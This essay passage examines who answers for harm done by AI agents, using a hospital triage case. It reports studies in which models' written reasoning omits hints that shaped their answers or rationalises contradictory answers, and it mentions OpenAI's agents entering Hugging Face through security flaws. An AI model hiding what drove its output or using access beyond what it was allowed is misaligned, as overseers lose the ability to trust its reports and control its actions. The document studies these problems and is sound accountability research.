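The examples show that responsibility does not require knowing the mechanism. They are weaker evidence about whether it requires knowing the reasons for a particular decision. A doctor who prescribes lithium can't say how it acts on the brain, but she can say that this patient should have it because he has bipolar disorder and it has helped people like him. The nurse could not have given a reason like that for the man's place in the queue.

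Testing can miss the danger of relying on an accurate prediction. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described programs that had learned from hospital records to rate pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true, but only because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide who could wait, it would have delayed treatment for some of the patients most at risk.

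Defenders of opaque systems say that the prediction was accurate and that the mistake would lie in using it for a different decision, so developers should test a system on the exact decision it will make. That is good advice, but a test against the old records would not have revealed the error, because those records already included the effects of intensive care. The researchers noticed it because they could read the rules of one of the programs they compared. A trial on real patients would probably also have exposed it, perhaps after some had died. The hospital's agent may have made the same mistake, if earlier patients with stomach pain did well because doctors had seen them quickly.

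*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. The hospital's agent is hard to classify this way because it officially only gave advice but in practice came close to acting alone.

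The nurse could responsibly have followed the agent without knowing its reasons if the hospital had tested it on this task and told her where it did badly. If an approval then turned out badly, she would be no more at fault than a doctor whose patient has a rare side effect from a well-tested drug. Without such tests, neither she nor the managers who told her to rely on the agent had its reasons or any grounds for trusting it. In both cases, the managers still owe the family an answer.

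### How much can anyone explain now?

An AI system could help people like Herbert and the nurse by showing its reasons, but only if those are its real reasons. Baum and colleagues say the explanation must give the information that actually led to the output, not reasons made up afterwards. The two main ways to look for this information in a language model are to study the calculations inside it and to read the reasoning it writes before it answers.

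The first approach, called interpretability, has had successes on small questions. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum while another computed that the last digit had to be 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used.

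The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only part of the calculation, and analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours. A night at the hospital involves 300 changes, each based on a patient's full record.

Written reasoning is much easier to read, and several experiments have tested how far to trust it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Brevity did not cause the omissions, since the reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than the reasoning that included it.

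Models' explanations look more reliable in other tests. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one film came out before another and whether it came out after it. A model that says "yes" to both and argues fluently for each answer is probably rationalising. This happened in 13% of pairs with GPT-4o mini, but in only 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with hints too complicated to use without working through them in writing. The models almost always revealed that they had used these hints.

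Written reasoning therefore seems most reliable when the model needs to write to solve the problem, and least reliable about small influences such as a hint or a prejudice. Discrimination like that against April is often a small influence. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. But in 2026 Anthropic tried and failed to trace its models' biased reasoning to a single cause, which suggests that the limits remain.

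Even a true explanation may not help the person who receives it. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI they were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points when they had advice from a model deliberately biased, for example, towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Among clinicians who were also shown which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, often parts unrelated to the disease, accuracy still fell by about 9 points. Baum and colleagues could say that a clearer explanation, with reasons given in words, would have done better than highlighted images. The clinicians would also have needed enough time and training to use it.

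### The right to an explanation

European law already requires some explanations. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The customer invoked the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to ask how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court.

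On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Automated credit assessment* that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The court said that handing over the algorithm is not enough, and that it may be appropriate to explain how different data would have changed the result. If the firm thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

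The law requires the reasons for one decision and little detail about the mechanism. The explanation must also describe the procedure "actually applied". An account like the one Claude gave of its addition would be easy to understand but would describe a procedure that the system never used.

The man's family might get little help from this ruling. The right concerns decisions made solely by automated means, and the hospital could argue that the nurse's click took this decision outside that category. The same court weakened that defence in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A bigger obstacle is that the GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died, so the family would probably have to rely on national law.

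Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives a person the right to demand from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that certain high-risk systems played in a decision that seriously affects her, and of the decision's main elements. These systems include those that rank emergency patients, so the hospital's agent may well be one.

Article 86 has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, because the Act's text, as amended in 2026 and reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, makes no exception for it. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says the rules on the high-risk systems that Article 86 covers start on 2 December 2027. Those rules determine which systems count as high-risk and require developers to tell deployers how their systems work. A patient can therefore already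 cite Article 86, but until December 2027 it is unclear how much a hospital would have to tell her.

A law can give a hospital a strong reason not to buy a system whose decisions the hospital will be unable to explain, even though no law can produce an explanation that nobody has.

### Checking without understanding

People can sometimes be sure that a machine is right without understanding what it did. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. A computer has checked the proof, which shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

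A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Someone who trusts the checker can rely on the result without following the argument, as long as she confirms that the statement proved is the one mathematicians asked about. A counterexample can leave an even wider gap between checking and understanding. In July 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao discussed one, found with an AI model, that refuted the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when certain formulas can be reversed. He noted that it was extremely quick to verify. Someone can do so without understanding why the counterexample exists or how anyone could have found it.

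That September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that the real goal is understanding and that solving problems is only a proxy for it. But someone who only needs a theorem to be true loses little by not understanding the proof. Nobody would call an engineer reckless for relying on a checked result that she could not follow.

The idea that people can be responsible for whatever they can check is hard to apply to other machines, because a proof checker needs an exact statement of what would count as success, and most actions in the world have no such statement. No doctor can follow the imagined later agent's plan for beds, ambulances and operating theatres. A simple program could confirm that the plan never puts two patients in one bed or one surgeon in two theatres, but no program could confirm that it treats the right people first, because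 nobody has written down exactly what that means, and doctors would disagree about it.

Waiting for the results is a poor substitute for being able to explain a decision. The man's death drew attention to his place in the queue, but too late to save him. If the agent had ranked another bleeding patient too low and that patient had survived by luck, the hospital might have counted the decision as a success.

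The hospital can still test the planner on past cases, have doctors examine a sample of its decisions, and begin with choices that staff can reverse. These checks give grounds for trust, as drug trials do, though they fall well short of proof. They are enough for responsible use if patients could reasonably accept the remaining risk. The managers are then responsible for that judgement, including how far they relied on the planner beyond what they had tested, but not for every step of a plan that nobody understands. If they let the planner make irreversible decisions about patients when they could neither follow its reasons nor test its results, their lack of understanding would be a large part of what they did wrong.

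## Can a system be built so that some human can always answer for it?

The tracing argument may show that the hospital's managers were wrong to use an agent that nobody could properly supervise or explain, but only after a man has died. It would be better to build such systems so that somebody can answer for them from the start. This is the purpose of "meaningful human control", which the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) endorsed in 2018 without defining it.

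Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit the harm weapons do, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. Many diplomats adopted it after talks on these weapons began in Geneva the following year, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, attribute the phrase's success partly to its simplicity. Governments and the public could understand it without technical knowledge, and it interested several states that were unenthusiastic about a ban. But states could also agree on the phrase while meaning different things by it.

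### Tracking and tracing

The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio and the EGE's rapporteur, Jeroen van den Hoven, published *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) nine days before the EGE issued its Statement. They first note that a person can be "in the loop" without having real control if, for instance, her job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. They build on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, in which a person controls an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is her own. They count the machine as part of that process, and their definition of meaningful human control sets two necessary conditions.

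The first is tracking, which requires the system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances" and people to be able to verify that it is. Whether a system meets this requirement depends on how it would behave if the circumstances were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but only because it was tracking the snow that most of the wolves stood in, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A weapon has to track both the facts and people's reasons. If there are children near the target, it must detect them, and if its commander would then call off the attack, it must hold fire.

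The reasons can come from people other than the operator. A self-driving car should follow the traffic laws that legislators made, even if its passenger is in a hurry. Human control does not guarantee good behaviour. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, because an unlawful attack suits her, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that she has the weapon under control and is guilty of what it does.

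The second is the tracing condition. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that judging when to use it is the army's job, while the commanders accept that job but overestimate what the weapon can do. Then nobody meets the condition, even though everyone means well.

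The tracing condition requires a suitable person to be in place before anything goes wrong, whereas the tracing argument looks back from a harm to an earlier choice, such as Dan's decision to drink. If a hospital fails the condition, its managers may still be to blame, by the tracing argument, for using a system that nobody understood. A hospital can also meet the condition and have an accident for which nobody is to blame.

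Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that such a person must check the system beforehand. Airliners have collision-avoidance systems that can swerve on their own, and pilots normally defer to them. Before the flight, a pilot should check, or have others check, that the system will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency. If she could have checked and did not, she may be responsible for a crash she could no longer prevent. But she has to rely on engineers and inspectors, so designers must make such checks reasonably easy.

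### What the hospital would have to change

Doctors usually order a queue by how much harm waiting might do to each patient. To test whether the agent tracked that reason, engineers could rerun the man's record, changing one detail at a time. He should move up if they added a racing pulse and falling blood pressure, but stay where he was if they changed only his address or first language. One death does not prove that the agent failed to track the right reasons, because the condition requires only enough reliability for the purpose. But the hospital would need results like these to show that it had control.

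The condition applies to the agent, the screen, the staff and the rules together, so the hospital would not have to perfect the agent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. Similarly, the hospital could have doctors rank every patient with unexplained stomach pain and leave the simpler cases to the agent.

The tracing condition would require different changes. The nurse probably knew that people would blame her for a bad approval, but knew little about the agent. The engineers knew more about the agent, but may have thought the queue was the hospital's responsibility. The hospital would need someone like a senior doctor who has studied the agent's mistakes, has the time and authority to act on them, and accepts that a patient's family may come to her for an answer. Appointing an untrained manager to this role would not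 meet the condition.

### What the control is for

Veluwenkamp (2022) doubts some defenders' view that tracking can help to show who is responsible. He distinguishes the reasons that move people from the reasons that count in favour of an action. Someone may take an umbrella because she believes it will rain, when in fact it will stay dry. He argues that a system must track the second kind, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory also requires responsiveness to reasons of that kind. A drug addict acts on a powerful motive but lacks the ability to respond to good reasons to stop.

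Many good reasons, however, are not specific to one person. The possibility that the man was bleeding gave the nurse, the managers and the engineers the same reason to want a doctor to see him soon. If the agent had responded to that reason, this would not have shown which of them was in control. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are shared in this way.

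Veluwenkamp describes three options for defenders of the account. They could reject those theories, let systems track people's motives after all, or rely on the tracing condition alone to determine who is responsible. He finds the last most plausible, and it seems best, because the first would make an engineering standard depend on a disputed theory of ethics, and the second would count a system as under control when it carried out its owner's prejudices.

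Tracking is still useful for preventing harm. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) return to their worry about gaps in control, which they define as cases in which a machine can cause things without the moral control it should have or at least imitate. They suggest four ways to close these gaps: meaningful human control, making the machine a moral agent, safety engineering and social control.

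Preventing harm and having someone to blame can require different things. If a hospital appointed a doctor who fully understood that its agent was dangerous, and the hospital kept using the agent anyway, there would be someone to blame when a patient died, but patients would be no safer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not be satisfied with this arrangement, because one reason they want a person to understand the system is so that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm.

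### Which reasons, and how much understanding

The phrase "relevant reasons" is vague. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the relevant reasons depend on the setting, and that a care robot should respond more to signs of distress than a shop robot should. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), a paper about authorship and generative AI, likewise holds that what makes control meaningful depends on its purpose.

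In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) adds that even when people agree on the reasons, these may not favour a single action. Suppose one patient is in severe pain but little danger, and another feels well but has a small chance of dying. Sensible doctors could disagree about whom to see first. An agent that responded to every relevant reason could choose either, so somebody would have to decide how it should choose. The hospital could publish a rule that puts danger before pain, and an inquiry could then check whether the agent followed it. But engineers cannot test whether the rule is right, so whether the agent is under meaningful human control is partly a moral question.

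Kozlovski also asks what it means to understand a system. Probably nobody understands a large language model well enough if understanding means expert knowledge of its inner logic. But if it means knowing how the system usually behaves, a doctor can learn that about an agent with one job, including which patients it tends to misjudge.

It is doubtful that anyone can do the same for a general-purpose agent, which can write programs, send messages and use whatever tools it finds. OpenAI's staff presumably knew their agents better than anyone else, but the agents got into Hugging Face through security flaws that nobody knew about. Military commanders already face this problem with autonomous weapons. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general should consider before using one. She would have to know, among other things, whether it could obey the laws of war in that particular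 place, whether the enemy could take it over, and whether her staff could switch it off in time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that we cannot assume commanders will manage this just because the procedures require it.

Knowing that their agents were unpredictable may be enough to make OpenAI's managers blameworthy for taking a risk, but it doesn't amount to understanding what the agents could do. An organisation can probably meet the tracing condition only by limiting an agent to work that somebody has studied. This is a significant drawback, because much of the appeal of a general-purpose agent is that it can do work nobody planned for.

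### Setting the terms in advance

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues try to adapt meaningful human control to agents that take many small steps. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approved every message, she might as well do the work herself, but if she read only summaries, she could miss serious mistakes.

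They propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. In it she states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when no rule applies, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she reviews what the agent did and revises the agenda. For instance, the agent may have a good reason each time it declines a meeting, yet over a week most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. She may notice her commitment to those students only when she sees the pattern, and can then add it to the agenda.

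If the agent does a kind of harm that her role required her to guard against, she must answer for it even if she did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues call this "strict moral answerability". The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that a person is not answerable for a harm if she had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it. Baum and colleagues reply that she had that opportunity earlier, when she could have taken precautions against that kind of harm. If she wrote or reviewed the agenda carelessly, she may also be to blame. If she did her part and the agent ignored the agenda, the developer has to answer. When she and the developer must both answer for a harm, each must answer for all of it.

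The reply to Shoemaker is persuasive because an explanation is a small thing to ask for, but it would be much less persuasive as a defence of punishing her. The proposal also guarantees only that someone owes an answer, and she may not have one. If the agent sent a confidential manuscript to the wrong person for reasons nobody can reconstruct, she can explain her precautions but not the mistake.

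Baum and colleagues admit that people may write agendas and sign inspection reports just to appear in control. They also limit their analysis of responsibility to one person supervising her own agents, so it does not yet cover an institution like the hospital. Part of it would still have helped there, since a rule that referred patients to a doctor after any drop of more than five places would have caught the change that moved the man from third to eleventh.

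They think today's agents do not yet meet the technical requirements of their proposal. They conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight, organisations should wait to deploy them until it is possible. This is demanding, but requiring control means little if people drop the requirement whenever a system fails to meet it.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems like the hospital's, both articles apply from 2 December 2027, as do the related rules on explanation, instead of from August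 2026 as the EU first planned.

The two articles cover much of the first half of the tracing condition, since they require someone who can understand the system. They do not require that person to accept moral responsibility for what it does. This is fortunate, because a hospital could otherwise use the law to turn its nurse into a moral crumple zone. A hospital that gave one nurse 300 changes a night would also struggle to show that it had organised effective oversight.

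In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued voluntary guidance for AI agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before using it, decide when a person must approve its actions, and make clear who is responsible for what. This suits agents better than having a person approve every step, as long as the organisation requires few enough approvals for people to take each one seriously.

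The weapons talks have produced much less. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that a review conference of the weapons convention ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without the convention's 128 member states agreeing to negotiate a binding ban. More than 100 states had wanted a new law, according to *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a Guardian report, but the convention works by consensus. The states agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) and *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) both attribute the outcome to US and Russian opposition. The laws of war still apply to autonomous weapons,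 but no treaty specifically requires meaningful human control over them, thirteen years after Article 36 introduced the phrase.

### Does required human review improve decisions?

In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee governments' algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms look acceptable.

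In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

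In 2023, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found something similar among American judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations about releasing defendants before trial. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Reviewers were more useful in a 2020 study of a Pennsylvania child welfare hotline by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues. A technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores, and staff were less likely to follow the recommendations that came with them. The staff had other information about the families, whereas the hospital's nurse had only a few seconds to look at her screen.

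None of these studies tested Article 14 or the supervision of agents that work for hours on their own. They suggest that requiring a person to approve each decision can make decisions worse, especially if she knows less than the system does. A reviewer may still be worth having if the people affected can bring their case to her and she can correct mistakes. But the hospital should find out whether its nurse's rejections improve the queue. If they do not, and she cannot explain the decisions either, her approval seems to serve no clear purpose.

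### Records of what an agent did, and for whom

A person who has to answer for an agent needs to know what it did. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed that agents carry identifiers and that organisations log the agents' actions. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed signed delegation, in which a person gives an agent a digital certificate that states what it may do on her behalf.

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show about blame |
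|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Which agent acted, and who runs it | Whether those who run it took reasonable care |
| Log | What the agent did, in what order, and who approved it | Whether the person who approved it had a real chance to judge it |
| Signed delegation | Who gave the agent its powers, and with what limits | Whether that person understood what the agent might do with them |

Signed delegation would be most useful when a stranger gives an order to someone else's agent, because both the agent and a later inquiry could see that the stranger had no authority. In the hospital, a signed delegation would show which manager gave the agent power over the queue.

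People can dispute ordinary logs because the logs often do not establish who wrote an entry or whether anyone has deleted one. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which people and agents sign every command and list the earlier messages they acted on. The commands go into a record that nobody can secretly alter. After a harm, the system re-runs the events without a given command to see whether the harm would still have happened. If either of two commands would have caused the harm on its own, the system assigns each a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Unlike the shares in Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem, these degrees need not add up to 1.

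Du and Chen's system finds someone culpable only if she both caused the harm and broke a duty that the organisation had registered. Without the second condition, a malicious participant could frame an innocent one. For example, a dishonest agent could decide to give a harmful order only if a colleague's routine message arrives. The message would then be a cause of the harm, although the colleague did nothing wrong.

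That protects people who follow the rules, but not people whose rules are unreasonable. The hospital required the nurse to check every change. The record would show that she approved the man's move after a few seconds and that he would have kept his place if she had rejected it. By the system's test, she could well be culpable. The same record would show that she had 300 changes to check that night, which is a good part of her defence, but someone would still have to ask whether her duty was fair. Du and Chen intend their results to inform human and legal judgement, not to replace it. Their system also covers only the recorded messages, so it would miss a manager telling the nurse in the corridor to hurry up.

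### Does "shared control" make sense?

The EGE asked whether humans and machines can share control and responsibility. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. On the night the man died, the agent largely determined the order of the queue, the nurse could stop individual changes, and the managers could change the rules or switch the agent off. In this sense they shared control, and the agent's control over the queue did not reduce the managers' control over whether to use the agent.

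Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish causing something from having moral control over it, which explains why responsibility need not be shared in the same way. The agent helped to cause the delay, but today's agents lack the stable moral judgement that would make them fitting targets of blame. Speaking of shared control is reasonable as long as nobody infers that the machine has taken over part of the responsibility.

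## Who pays for the harm if no one is to blame?

The man who died in the hospital case may have supported a family. They would need money whether or not the inquiry found anyone to blame, and the law can often provide it. Lawmakers can make someone liable simply because she is well placed to prevent a harm, insure against it or bear the cost.

### The hospital case under three kinds of liability

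Under fault liability, people pay for harm they cause through negligence, but they are not always morally to blame for it. In 1971 the English Court of Appeal considered the case of a learner driver who had hit a lamp post and broken her instructor's knee. It held her to the standard of a competent driver, which she could not yet meet. Lord Denning, one of the judges, said she was not morally at fault but was liable in law because she had insurance.

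The man's family would have a good case against the hospital, since reasonable managers would not give one nurse 300 changes to check in a night. But if the hospital had tested the agent well and given the nurse enough time, the family would probably get nothing. Courts also tend to ask narrow questions about fault. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that when a driver runs over a pedestrian in an SUV, the court asks whether she was speeding or drunk, not whether she needed such a large car. A court might similarly examine how the hospital used its agent without asking whether it should have used one at all.

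According to Lawfare, strict liability applies even to people who took all due care, for example when they keep wild animals or store explosives in populated areas. If a strict rule covered the hospital's agent, the family would only have to show that the agent's change led to the death. That could still be difficult, because nobody can be certain that ward staff would have caught the bleed if the patient had stayed in third place.

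Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for the wrongs its employees do at work. If the nurse approved the change carelessly, the hospital has to pay even if its managers did nothing wrong. But if she did as well as anyone could in a few seconds, the hospital is not vicariously liable, because the agent that moved the man is not an employee. The hospital would have been liable if a human clerk had carelessly moved him, so by replacing its clerks with software, it may escape a liability it used to have.

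### Software as a defective product

Since 1985, European law has made manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, even without proof of fault. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the old rules and explicitly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. National parliaments have to turn it into domestic law, and some are late. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

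The man's heirs could claim from the developer, or from a company that sold the agent under its own name. The hospital would count as a manufacturer only if it had built the agent itself or substantially modified it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after it is sold. The liability is therefore less strict than it sounds, because an agent that makes fewer dangerous mistakes than clerks did may be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect, and then the developer owes the family nothing. But a developer can foresee that a tired nurse will approve changes without studying them, so a screen that hid a drop of eight places among hundreds of trivial changes might itself be a defect.

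Since nobody can explain why the agent moved the man, the European Union's rules on evidence would matter a great deal. Once the family had shown that their claim was plausible, the developer would have to disclose relevant evidence, and the court could order it to do so in a form that people can easily understand. The court would presume a defect if:

- the developer failed to disclose that evidence;
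- the agent broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the agent was defective and such a defect typically causes this kind of death, the court would also presume that the defect caused this one. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but that will be hard if it does not understand its own system. The company that sold the system therefore bears most of the legal risk when no one can explain what the system did.

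If the manufacturer of Matthias's lift still controlled the software, for example because it could send updates, the directive would also not let it escape liability by arguing that the lift had changed itself since leaving the factory. Another person's mistake does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim either, so the developer could not pay the family less by pointing to the nurse's click.

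Under the directive, a manufacturer still generally escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This is close to the situation that worried Matthias, so the directive may leave some victims without compensation in the cases where it is also hardest to find someone to blame.

These rules also cover only certain kinds of damage. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its brand does not have to pay under these rules if the agent only loses a customer's money. Only human beings can claim, so Hugging Face could not use the rules after the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

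### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law for cases that depend on fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the law's two main tools would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume a causal link that the victim would otherwise have had to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so that October.

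The official reason for the withdrawal was that there was "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The announcement came shortly after US vice-president JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

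Victims of financial loss, damaged reputations or discrimination now have to rely mostly on other laws, which differ between countries and may give them less help in proving their case. April, the applicant whom a biased program rejected, would be one of them. But the proposal had a serious weakness, because it apparently excluded harm from human decisions that an AI system had only informed. The hospital could therefore have argued that the proposal did not cover the man's death, since the nurse had given approval. Verfassungsblog suggests that courts might have rejected this argument if the system had largely shaped the decision.

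In October 2026 members of the European Parliament argued about reviving AI liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and asked for a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was enough. But the Act mainly regulates how companies prevent harm, and victims need a way to get compensation when prevention fails. A study for Parliament, Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible for each. One advantage is that victims would know whom to sue.

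### "The AI did it"

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying his ticket. Another page on the site contradicted this, and the airline refused him a refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot".

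In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal member who decided the case thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages because Air Canada had been negligent in not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An airline that had taken such care might have won, so the case does not prove that companies are liable for whatever their AI systems do, though it is sometimes cited that way.

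California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, created by the 2025 bill AB 316 and in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to an analysis for the California Legislature, no earlier statute had dealt with this defence, so it was left to judges. The law's effect is limited because defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The hospital could not argue that the agent did it, but it could still make the stronger argument that nobody could have foreseen that the agent would do it.

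The Munich regional court went further in one respect when it ruled against Google on 28 May 2026 over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results (LG München I, 2026). When someone typed in a publisher's name, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The summary then said that the publisher was indeed known for dubious practices. It had mixed up the publisher with other companies, and none of the pages it linked to made the connection.

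The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because only Google could influence the AI system and its algorithms. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that people are liable for false statements even if others could check them, and that the summaries would be of little use if everyone had to check them. It added that the linked websites had never made the claims, so if Google were not liable for them, the publisher would have nobody to sue.

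The court did not have to find Google at fault, but it only ordered the company to stop and awarded no damages. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) welcomes such rulings because if companies had to pay for the mistakes of human writers, lawyers and doctors but not for those of AI systems, they would have a reason to replace people with AI even where it did the job worse.

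### From the driver to the company

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who has to answer for a self-driving car. Regulators can authorise a car to drive itself only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat cannot be guilty of offences such as speeding or dangerous driving, but they remain responsible for matters like insurance and must take over if the car gives them proper warning. The company can be fined or lose its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it misleads regulators about safety.

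The driver in the Florida Tesla case would not have had this protection, because his car only assisted him and he was supposed to keep watching. Jacinta, whose car alerted her too late, would probably have it. The Act makes it much harder to use a driver as a moral crumple zone, provided regulators authorise only cars that can drive without her help.

Under an earlier Act, passed in 2018, the insurer pays the victims when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so victims do not have to wait while it argues with the manufacturer about software. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the whole 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027.

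### Comparing the agent with a careful person

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) addresses the problem that a hospital may owe less after replacing its clerks with software. Many laws make liability depend on what someone intended or knew. Today's AI programs have no intentions of the human kind, so a company could avoid liability under such laws by using one.

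Ayres and Balkin argue that courts should ignore intentions and apply objective standards, usually reasonable care. The law sometimes considers what a person intended in order to protect her liberty, since people who fear a lawsuit over an honest mistake may say nothing, but a program has no such liberty to protect. They think using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. A careful clerk would not have moved the man from third place to eleventh without a reason, so the hospital would have to pay as if a clerk had done it.

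But they do not apply the comparison consistently. When a chatbot invents crimes that someone supposedly committed, they would ask whether the designers took reasonable care, not whether a careful journalist would have written the same. If a court took that approach to the hospital, the family would again have to find a careless person.

Ayres and Balkin leave little room for a truly ownerless agent, because they think the rights and duties at stake always belong to human beings. A victim could sue the people who designed, deployed or hosted the agent. That is right in principle, but it is of little use if the victim cannot find those people or they have no money.

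### Treating advanced AI like dynamite

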